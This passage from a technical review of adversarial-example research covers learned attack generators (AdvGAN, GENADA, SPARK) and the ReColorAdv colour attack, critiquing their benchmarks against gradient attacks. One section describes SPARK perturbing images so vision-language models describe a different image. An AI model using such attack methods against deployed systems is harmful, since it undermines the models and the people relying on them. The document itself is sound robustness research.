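*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced AdvGAN, which adds a third network, a discriminator that learns to tell perturbed images from real ones. The generator learns to fool both the discriminator and the target. A further term, max(0, ‖G(x)‖2 − c), penalises perturbations whose ℓ2 length exceeds c. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time, compared with 91.1% without the discriminator and 86.2% with an objective like Baluja and Fischer's, which uses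 a plain penalty on length. The discriminator's benefit is odd, because fooling it has nothing to do with the target's loss. It may help by making training more stable.

AdvGAN produced 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds, not counting the time to train its generator. FGSM took 0.06 seconds, and an optimisation-based attack took more than three hours.

The most useful comparison comes from a public challenge to attack Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network. AdvGAN reduced the network's accuracy to 88.93% when its generator had trained on that network. Mądry and colleagues had measured 89.3% with 100 PGD steps and 20 restarts on a network trained in the same way with the same radius. The difference is only about 40 test images, so one forward pass did about as well as 2,000 gradient steps per image, though the two figures may come from different copies of the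 network.

AdvGAN can also attack models whose gradients are hidden, by training a copy of the target on the target's outputs. Xiao and colleagues found that continually updating the copy with the target's outputs on the latest adversarial examples raised the attack's success rate from 10% to 79% on one CIFAR-10 network and from 13% to 82% on another. Haldar and Song describe this procedure as equivalent to their game between a model and an attack network. But in their game the model is trained to resist the attack, whereas AdvGAN's copy is trained to reproduce the target's mistakes.

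*NODE-AdvGAN* (Xie, Wu and He, 2024) replaces AdvGAN's generator with a learned differential equation that changes the image gradually. The generator takes two to eight Euler steps and clips the perturbation to the ℓ∞ ball. It works like an iterative attack whose update rule is learned in training instead of computed from the target's gradient. Xie and colleagues report higher success than both AdvGAN and gradient-based attacks, on the original target and on other models.

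### Haldar and Song's tests in two dimensions

Haldar and Song tested their theory on four sets of two-dimensional points (circles, moons, streaks and polynomials) with an attack radius of 0.2. They alternated between updating a classifier and an attack network for 100 epochs. For each label, one part of the attack network produces a direction and another sets the fraction of the radius to use.

In plots of the learned attack, the arrows closely follow the input gradient for ℓ2 and point only along the diagonals for ℓ∞. Haldar and Song take this as support for projected gradient flow as the best attack. But the one-step attacks for a linear loss have the same directions, since a sign step in two dimensions always lies on a diagonal. So the plots show that the network learned something close to the one-step attack, but they can't show that it found the worst perturbation where the gradient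 at x is misleading.

Haldar and Song then compared the attack network with FGSM and with PGD, which used 50 steps of size 0.01 and ten restarts. On test data, their classifier's losses under the three attacks approached those of a PGD-trained classifier. On streaks, where FGSM and PGD reached clearly different losses, the attack network ended at a loss near FGSM's.

The loss comparison is uneven because the PGD used here stops as soon as an input is misclassified. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 at the start, each step cuts the lead by 0.3, and the lowest possible lead in the ball is −2. PGD stops at a lead of −0.1 with a loss of 0.74, while the largest possible loss is 2.13. An attack network that continues to a lead of −1 reaches a loss of 1.31 and looks much stronger, although both attacks cause the same error.

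Stopping early does not reduce the number of errors, so the error rates are a fairer comparison. By that measure, the attack network was weaker than PGD on circles and streaks and about as strong on moons. It also had less information than PGD, because it could not compute gradients at the test points.

For regression, Haldar and Song used two standard data sets, Boston house prices and diabetes progression, with ℓ2 perturbations. The two robust models again had similar losses. They also say that the attack network beats PGD at larger radii, but the appendix they cite contains no such comparison. If each PGD step has length 0.01, 50 steps cover a distance of at most 0.5, which is too short to cross an ℓ2 ball with a radius above 0.25. The attack network could therefore win at large radii just because PGD had too few steps.

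### GENADA against iterative FGSM

Baronov and colleagues tested GENADA on three two-class time-series datasets, PowerCons (180 test series), GunPoint (150) and Strawberry (370). They attacked a transformer (PatchTST), a convolutional network (ResCNN) and an LSTM, which reads the series step by step. The ℓ∞ radius was between 0.3 and 0.4 on normalised data.

GENADA has two versions. One produces the whole perturbation at once, while the iterative version runs the generator several times, usually 5 or 15, and feeds it the partly perturbed series each time. The baselines were FGSM and iterative FGSM with ten steps. The table gives fooling rates.

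| Data set and target | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | GENADA, one step | GENADA, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons, LSTM | 36.1% | 11.3% | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| PowerCons, PatchTST | 38.2% | 67.4% | 66.1% | 57.2% |
| PowerCons, ResCNN | 38.2% | 88.7% | 45.6% | 74.4% |
| GunPoint, LSTM | 53.3% | 82.0% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
| GunPoint, PatchTST | 87.6% | 96.9% | 77.3% | 90.7% |
| GunPoint, ResCNN | 6.4% | 98.9% | 87.3% | 77.3% |
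| Strawberry, LSTM | 82.4% | 87.3% | 78.9% | 75.7% |
| Strawberry, PatchTST | 62.9% | 89.3% | 95.1% | 90.0% |
| Strawberry, ResCNN | 22.7% | 96.9% | 97.3% | 53.0% |
| Average | 48% | 80% | 71% | 74% |

The better GENADA version beats iterative FGSM in three of the nine cases. On average, both versions do much better than FGSM but worse than iterative FGSM.

Even this comparison favours GENADA, because each figure is the best result from several generators. Baronov and colleagues tried five architectures. If five generators all had a true fooling rate of 70%, each rate measured on 150 test series would have a standard error of about 3.7 points. With independent errors, the highest of the five measured rates would be about 74% on average. The generators share the same test series, so the real effect is probably smaller. Choosing the generator on separate validation data would remove this bias.

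The iterative version could in principle copy the one-step version by giving the same output every time. Its lower score on the last target (53.0% against 97.3%) therefore points to a failure of training rather than a limit on what the generator can represent.

GENADA was the fastest attack at test time. Baronov and colleagues show this in a scatter plot that excludes training time, and they give no times in the text.

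In their view, a generator that perfectly copies iterative FGSM cannot exceed the original's fooling rate. But on two of the Strawberry targets, one architecture had a higher fooling rate than the attack it was copying. Its copying errors must have produced successful perturbations that iterative FGSM had missed.

### What a win over a gradient attack can mean

When a learned attack function reaches a higher average loss than a gradient attack on the same inputs and in the same ball, the gradient attack has failed to find the maximum loss for at least some of those inputs. A higher fooling rate is harder to interpret.

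The clearest case is the LSTM trained on PowerCons, where iterative GENADA scored 67.4% and iterative FGSM 11.3%. Plain FGSM scored 36.1% with the same loss and labels. An iterative attack that does worse than a single step has almost certainly gone wrong, and random restarts were an obvious remedy. This result is therefore stronger evidence that the baseline was weak than that GENADA is strong.

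On Strawberry, the difference is one or two of the 370 test series for ResCNN and about 21 for PatchTST. The PatchTST difference is harder to dismiss, but part of it could come from how the fooling rate is defined. Iterative FGSM uses the true label, so if the target already misclassifies a series, it pushes the prediction further towards the wrong class and the predicted class stays the same. GENADA's generator doesn't receive the label, so it tends to push each series away from the class it resembles. This can turn a wrong prediction into a right one, which lowers the loss but still counts towards the fooling rate.

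For example, if a target is 90% accurate, the exact pointwise attack has a fooling rate of at most 90%, while an attack function without labels could reach 100%. Robust accuracy does not have this problem with two classes, but with more it can also rank attacks differently from the loss, as the margin attacks showed.

### Learned starting points

A trained network can also supply the starting point for a gradient attack instead of replacing the attack. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a generator called SPARK. The attack targets vision-language models, which can describe images in words. It perturbs one image within an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255 so that the model describes it as if it were a second image.

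SPARK applies the same small network four times, and each pass refines the perturbation. A gradient attack can then continue from the result. The table shows average success against six open models for the strongest of the three gradient attacks tested.

| Start | Gradient steps | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0 | 53.4% |
| Learned | 50 | 63.4% |
| Random | 300 | 61.6% |
| Learned | 300 | 69.0% |
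| Random | 600 | 66.8% |
| Learned | 600 | 70.2% |

Fifty steps from a learned start do slightly better than 300 from a random start. The advantage shrinks with more steps but is still 3.4 points at 600, so the learned start does more than save time.

Combining the generator with gradient steps also works better on new data than using the generator alone. On photographs from a different data set, SPARK without gradient steps succeeded only 19.9% of the time. The gradient attack with 300 steps succeeded 43.0% of the time from a random start and 52.0% of the time from SPARK's perturbation.

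These results do not measure the attack gap, because the attacker has no access to the target's gradients and neither SPARK nor the gradient attack maximises the target's own loss. Both methods make the perturbed image resemble the second image in the internal representations of three public image encoders, and rely on the effect carrying over to the target. An attack succeeds if another language model gives the target's descriptions of the two images a similarity score of at least 0.5. A lower loss does not always raise the success rate. Shahgir and colleagues found that a generator with separate weights for each pass reached a lower training and validation loss than SPARK, but its success rate was 50.8%, compared with 53.4% for SPARK.

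Unlike PGD, an attack function may also need retraining when the radius changes. Shrinking SPARK's perturbations to fit a radius of 8/255 gave at most 5.3% success, while a generator trained for that radius reached 22.1%.

### Comparing on equal terms

A fair test would first restrict both attacks to the same ℓp ball. A soft penalty like AdvGAN's does not guarantee that perturbations stay inside the ball, so the tester should project every final perturbation onto it before scoring.

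Attacks being compared should also have the same information. If PGD uses the true label, the attack function should receive it too. If the function must work without gradients at test time, it makes sense to compare it with other attacks under the same restriction as well as with PGD.

The tester needs the average loss on new inputs to measure how close an attack comes to the pointwise maximum. For this measurement, PGD should keep running after the first error and return the perturbation with the highest loss. Robust accuracy instead measures how many errors an attack causes, so both attacks should use a loss suited to causing errors, such as the margin, when they are compared on it.

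Computation is the hardest thing to equalise. If training takes computation C and the function then takes c per input, an attacker with N inputs to perturb uses C/N + c on each. A per-input attack should get the same amount. For one-step GENADA on Strawberry, each epoch passes 613 training series forwards and backwards through the target. Baronov and colleagues say that their attacks typically stopped improving after 10 to 100 epochs. Spread over the 370 test series, that is 17 to 166 gradient computations per series, while iterative FGSM used ten. Training all five architectures to pick the best one multiplies this by about five. With the same amount of computation, iterative FGSM could have been restarted many times.

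A learned attack function can save computation overall when N is large. Training SPARK took as much computation as about 230,000 of the 300-step attacks in the table. If 50 steps from a learned start replace 300 from a random one, the computation saved equals that used for training after roughly 280,000 images. For a version of the attack with five encoders, which takes more computation, Shahgir and colleagues put this number at about 22,000 images. An attack function is therefore much better suited to adversarial training or very large collections of images than to evaluating one model on a test set of 10,000.

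Finally, the test should include the true maximum loss wherever it can be computed. This would be easy in Haldar and Song's two-dimensional problems. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.2 with 1,681 points, which a small network can evaluate almost instantly. The highest loss on the grid would give a close estimate of the attack gap at every test point, for both the attack network and PGD.

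## Experiments: one function applied to every pixel of an image

In Laidlaw and Feizi's functional threat model, the attacker searches separately for each image, as in a pointwise attack, but must apply the same function to every pixel. Within an ℓ∞ ball of a given radius, this restriction can lower the highest loss the attacker can reach but cannot raise it. The attack is a threat because it makes larger changes than the usual ball allows, so it also tests whether ℓp robustness carries over to changes outside the ball.

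### The functional threat model

The attacker turns the pixels (c₁, …, cₙ) into (f(c₁), …, f(cₙ)). Each c can be a single brightness value or a colour, written as three numbers. Two conditions limit f:

- **Bound:** f changes no value by more than ε.
- **Smoothness:** if two values are close together, f changes them by nearly the same amount.

Without the smoothness condition, applying the same function to every pixel would barely restrict the attacker. For example, with ε = 0.1, f could map 0.50 to 0.60 and 0.51 to 0.41. If all the pixels in a greyscale image had different values, such functions could produce every perturbation in the ℓ∞ ball, and the functional attack would be the same as the pointwise one. Smoothness makes pixels with similar values change by similar amounts, which helps preserve edges and shading.

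Laidlaw and Feizi also considered limiting how fast f itself changes. They rejected this because a constant function would satisfy the limit while erasing the image.

### ReColorAdv

ReColorAdv attacks an image by changing its colours with one function f, which it stores on a grid of points in colour space. The RGB version has 25 levels per channel, so the grid holds new values for 15,625 colours. For a colour between grid points, ReColorAdv takes a weighted average of the values at the eight corners of the surrounding cube (trilinear interpolation). In a one-dimensional example, if f adds 0.06 at the grid point 0.5 and 0.02 at the next grid point, 0.6, then it adds 0.7 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.048 at 0.53.

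ReColorAdv still uses the input gradient to search. By the chain rule, the gradient for a grid value is the sum of the input gradients of all pixels with nearby colours, each multiplied by its interpolation weight. Suppose two pixels have the same value and their gradient entries are 3 and −2. A pointwise attacker raises the first by ε and lowers the second by ε, which increases the linearised loss by 5ε. ReColorAdv has to change both by the same amount. The entries sum to 1, so raising both by ε increases the linearised loss by only ε.

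In the main tests, Laidlaw and Feizi ran 300 gradient steps, clipped the grid values to the bound and kept the step with the lowest value of their objective. This margin-based objective stops improving once the prediction is wrong, so they were searching for errors rather than the highest loss. The printed formula has the wrong sign for an untargeted attack. They enforce smoothness only through a penalty, so the attack has no precisely defined set of allowed perturbations and no exact maximum to compare it with.

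Laidlaw and Feizi tried several colour spaces, chiefly RGB and CIELUV. CIELUV separates lightness from colour and places colours so that the distance between them roughly matches the difference people see. They bounded the change by 0.1 per channel in RGB and 0.06 per rescaled coordinate in CIELUV. They say that the CIELUV bound allows a change of 6 in lightness and 3 in each colour coordinate, but their rescaling formula gives 12 for the colour coordinates. If they used that formula, the attack can change colour much more than they intended.

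### Larger changes and the ℓ∞ ball

When the bounds are equal, every functional perturbation lies in the ℓ∞ ball, so the functional attack can't do better than the exact pointwise attack. But the RGB bound of 0.1 is about 3.2 times the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. A single function can brighten a whole image by 0.1, which is outside the usual ball, but it can't brighten only one of two equal pixels by 0.03, which is inside the ball.

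A first-order estimate shows when the functional attack's larger bound outweighs the restriction of using one function for every pixel. The estimate ignores smoothness and sums the input gradients of all pixels with the same colour, separately for each channel. The functional attack raises the linearised loss by 0.1 times the sum of the absolute values of these totals, while the pointwise attack raises it by 8/255 times ‖g‖1. The functional attack therefore raises it more if the sum of absolute values is more than 31% of ‖g‖1. In the example with entries 3 and −2, the sum is only 20% of ‖g‖1, so the pointwise attack raises the linearised loss more.

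### Combining the two kinds of change

Laidlaw and Feizi prove that combining functional and additive changes allows perturbations that neither allows alone. In their theorem, the attacker first multiplies every pixel of a greyscale image by a number between 1 − ε₂ and 1 + ε₂, then changes each pixel separately by up to ε₁. The result holds if ε₂ > ε₁ > 0, the image has at least two pixels and one of them is brighter than ε₁/ε₂.

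With ε₁ = 0.03 and ε₂ = 0.1, an attack can darken the image (0.5, 0.8) by 10% to get (0.45, 0.72), then raise the first pixel by 0.03 to get (0.48, 0.72). An additive attack alone can't produce this image, because the second pixel has changed by 0.08, which is more than ε₁. Multiplication alone can't either, because the second pixel requires a factor of 0.9, which would turn the first into 0.45 instead of 0.48.

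The theorem compares sets of images and does not show that the extra images have a higher loss. The combined attack can also move a pixel further than either attack alone, by up to 0.11 for the second pixel here, so some of its strength may come from larger perturbations alone.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Laidlaw and Feizi tested ReColorAdv, StAdv, and an ℓ∞ attack with radius 8/255. StAdv is a spatial attack that shifts pixels slightly along a smooth flow. They combined attacks by optimising all their parameters together. The table gives accuracy for networks trained in different ways, including with TRADES, which trains a network to keep its outputs similar under ℓ∞ attack.

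| Trained against | No attack | ReColorAdv (RGB) | ReColorAdv (CIELUV) | ℓ∞ | CIELUV and ℓ∞ | CIELUV, ℓ∞ and spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.2% | 5.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ReColorAdv (CIELUV) | 88.7% | 43.5% | 45.8% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| ℓ∞ | 84.8% | 74.9% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| All three | 88.9% | 30.6% | 17.2% | 7.3% | 5.5% | 3.6% |
| ℓ∞, with TRADES | 84.4% | 81.3% | 59.2% | 53.6% | 22.0% | 5.7% |

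ReColorAdv is weaker than the ℓ∞ attack on the undefended network, even though its bounds are larger. The choice of colour space matters much more for the TRADES network than for the undefended one: the TRADES network loses only 3 points to the RGB version but 25 to the CIELUV version.

Combining ReColorAdv with the ℓ∞ attack fools the TRADES network on some images that withstand each attack separately. ReColorAdv alone lowers the network's accuracy from 84.4% by 25.2 points, and the ℓ∞ attack alone lowers it by 30.8. Running them separately and counting any success would leave an accuracy of at least 84.4 − 25.2 − 30.8 = 28.4%. The combined attack leaves 22.0%, so at least 6.4% of the test images fall only to the combination.

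The search over colours had probably not converged after 100 steps. Increasing the steps from 100 to 300 lowered the TRADES network's accuracy from 64.8% to 59.2% under ReColorAdv and from 29.0% to 22.0% under the combination with ℓ∞. Under ℓ∞ alone, accuracy fell only from 53.8% to 53.6%. Training against all three attacks used only 100 steps, which may partly explain why it worked so badly.

Converting images to greyscale does not stop ReColorAdv. An undefended network that did this before classifying them was 4.1% accurate under the CIELUV attack, so changes in lightness are enough for the attack to succeed.

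### How visible the changes are

Laidlaw and Feizi justify the larger bounds by arguing that people notice a uniform change less than separate changes to each pixel. They measured visibility with LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal activations on two images. For a given error rate, combining ReColorAdv with ℓ∞ changes gave the lowest LPIPS distance. But LPIPS only approximates human judgement, and they did not test these images on people.

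In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) ran a human study on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Participants saw an original and an altered image for one second each and said whether the two images were the same.

| Attack and bound | Pairs people called different | Success against a network trained on that attack |
|---|---|---|
| ReColorAdv, 0.03 | 14% | 14.8% |
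| ReColorAdv, 0.06 | 42% | 30.8% |
| ReColorAdv, 0.12 | 75% | 71.1% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 11% | 44.3% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39% | 55.7% |

People noticed ReColorAdv at the original bound of 0.06 about as often as the ℓ∞ attack at 8/255. This undercuts the claim that ReColorAdv's changes are less visible, although a uniform change may still be larger than an equally visible non-uniform one. The ℓ∞ attack was also much more successful at these bounds. The study did not include combined attacks, and visibility could differ on CIFAR-10's much smaller images.

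LPIPS tracked human judgement well (a correlation of 0.94) when Laidlaw and colleagues averaged over many images for each attack and bound. Human judgement of single images is harder to predict. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 automatic measures with human ratings of colour-based and diffusion-based attacks, and even the most consistent measure rarely had a correlation above 0.3.

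One of their attacks, SemAdv, shifts the hue and saturation of every pixel by the same amount, so it is functional in Laidlaw and Feizi's sense. It fooled an ImageNet network trained against ℓ∞ attacks on only 14% of images. People rated its images −1.06 on average, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to 2 (definitely real), compared with 0.92 for unaltered photographs. A more elaborate recolouring attack succeeded on 92% of images but scored −1.69. Neither attack has ReColorAdv's tight bound on colour changes, so these ratings are weak evidence about ReColorAdv.

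### How far ℓp robustness carries over to colour

A first-order argument suggests that ℓp training should help against colour changes, but that training against colour changes need not help against ℓp attacks. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, show that for small colour changes, the loss rises by the radius times a restricted dual norm, the largest value of g·z over colour directions z of ℓp norm 1. This norm is at most ‖g‖q, because the colour directions are a subset of all directions. Training that lowers ‖g‖q therefore also limits small colour attacks. Training against colour attacks only has to flatten the loss in colour directions and can leave it steep elsewhere. Laidlaw and Feizi's results fit this pattern, since the ℓ∞-trained network kept 50.6% accuracy under ReColorAdv, while the ReColorAdv-trained network kept only 5.7% under ℓ∞.

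Xie and colleagues emphasise a conflict between the two goals. They assume that the gradient g must satisfy g·u ≥ C for some direction u that matters for the task. With u = (3, 4) and C = 10, the shortest such gradient has ℓ2 length 10/5 = 2. If the first axis is the colour direction and the gradient must be zero along it, the shortest length is 10/4 = 2.5, so an ℓ2 attack of a given size increases the loss by 25% more, to first order. This figure is for complete insensitivity to colour. The assumption is also doubtful, since a confident classifier can have a loss gradient close to zero.

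Later tests on CIFAR-10 closely match the 2019 figures for transfer to ReColorAdv. The 2020 rows below come from Laidlaw and colleagues, and the 2025 rows come from *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, by Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues. All the networks were trained with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and the ReColorAdv bound was 0.06.

| Year and training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ReColorAdv | Spatial |
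|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 54.5% | 4.8% |
| 2020, TRADES | 84.9% | 52.5% | 60.6% | 9.2% |
| 2025, ℓ∞ | 85.5% | 51.0% | 56.3% | 6.3% |
| 2025, ℓ∞ with a noise penalty | 80.7% | 46.1% | 70.5% | 34.6% |

ℓ∞ training thus gives substantial protection against bounded colour changes and almost none against spatial ones. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, had found that defences of the time gave little robustness to attacks they had not trained on, so ReColorAdv is a partial exception. The protection was weaker on larger photographs. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests on 100 ImageNet classes, an ℓ∞-trained network fell from 81.7% to 37.5% under ReColorAdv.

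*On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) offers a possible reason why the protection is incomplete. Adversarially trained networks did better than ordinary networks and random guessing on CIFAR images reduced to their average colour, so they seem to rely more on overall colour, which a colour attack can change.

The noise penalty in the last row of the table discourages changes in a network's scores when random noise is added to the image. Dai and colleagues motivate such penalties with a bound showing that the losses under two attacks can't differ much if neither attack can move the scores far. The penalty raised accuracy by 14 points under ReColorAdv but lowered it by about 5 points both without an attack and under ℓ∞. However, they ran ReColorAdv for only 20 steps, and Laidlaw and Feizi's attack was still improving between 100 and 300 steps, so the 2025 figures probably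 overstate robustness to colour changes.

Training on colour attacks as well as ℓp attacks does not clearly make a network more robust. Xie and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on two ℓp attacks and five colour attacks together. Its accuracy was 93.7% without an attack, 26.0% under ℓ∞ and 49.7% under ReColorAdv. Their own method, which sends each image through a part of the network specialised for one group of attacks, reached 34.4% under ℓ∞ and 47.2% under ReColorAdv. Both networks are more accurate on unaltered images than the ℓ∞-trained networks in the table, but less robust to ℓ∞ attacks and no more robust to ReColorAdv. However, the architectures and attack settings differ.

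Laidlaw and Feizi applied a colour change and an ℓ∞ perturbation to the same image, but none of these later studies did. When Dai and colleagues trained a network from scratch on ℓ2, ℓ∞, spatial and colour attacks, it kept 37.4% accuracy against the worst of the four for each image. That is much higher than the TRADES network's 5.7% in 2019, but an attacker who combines the changes could lower the 37.4%.
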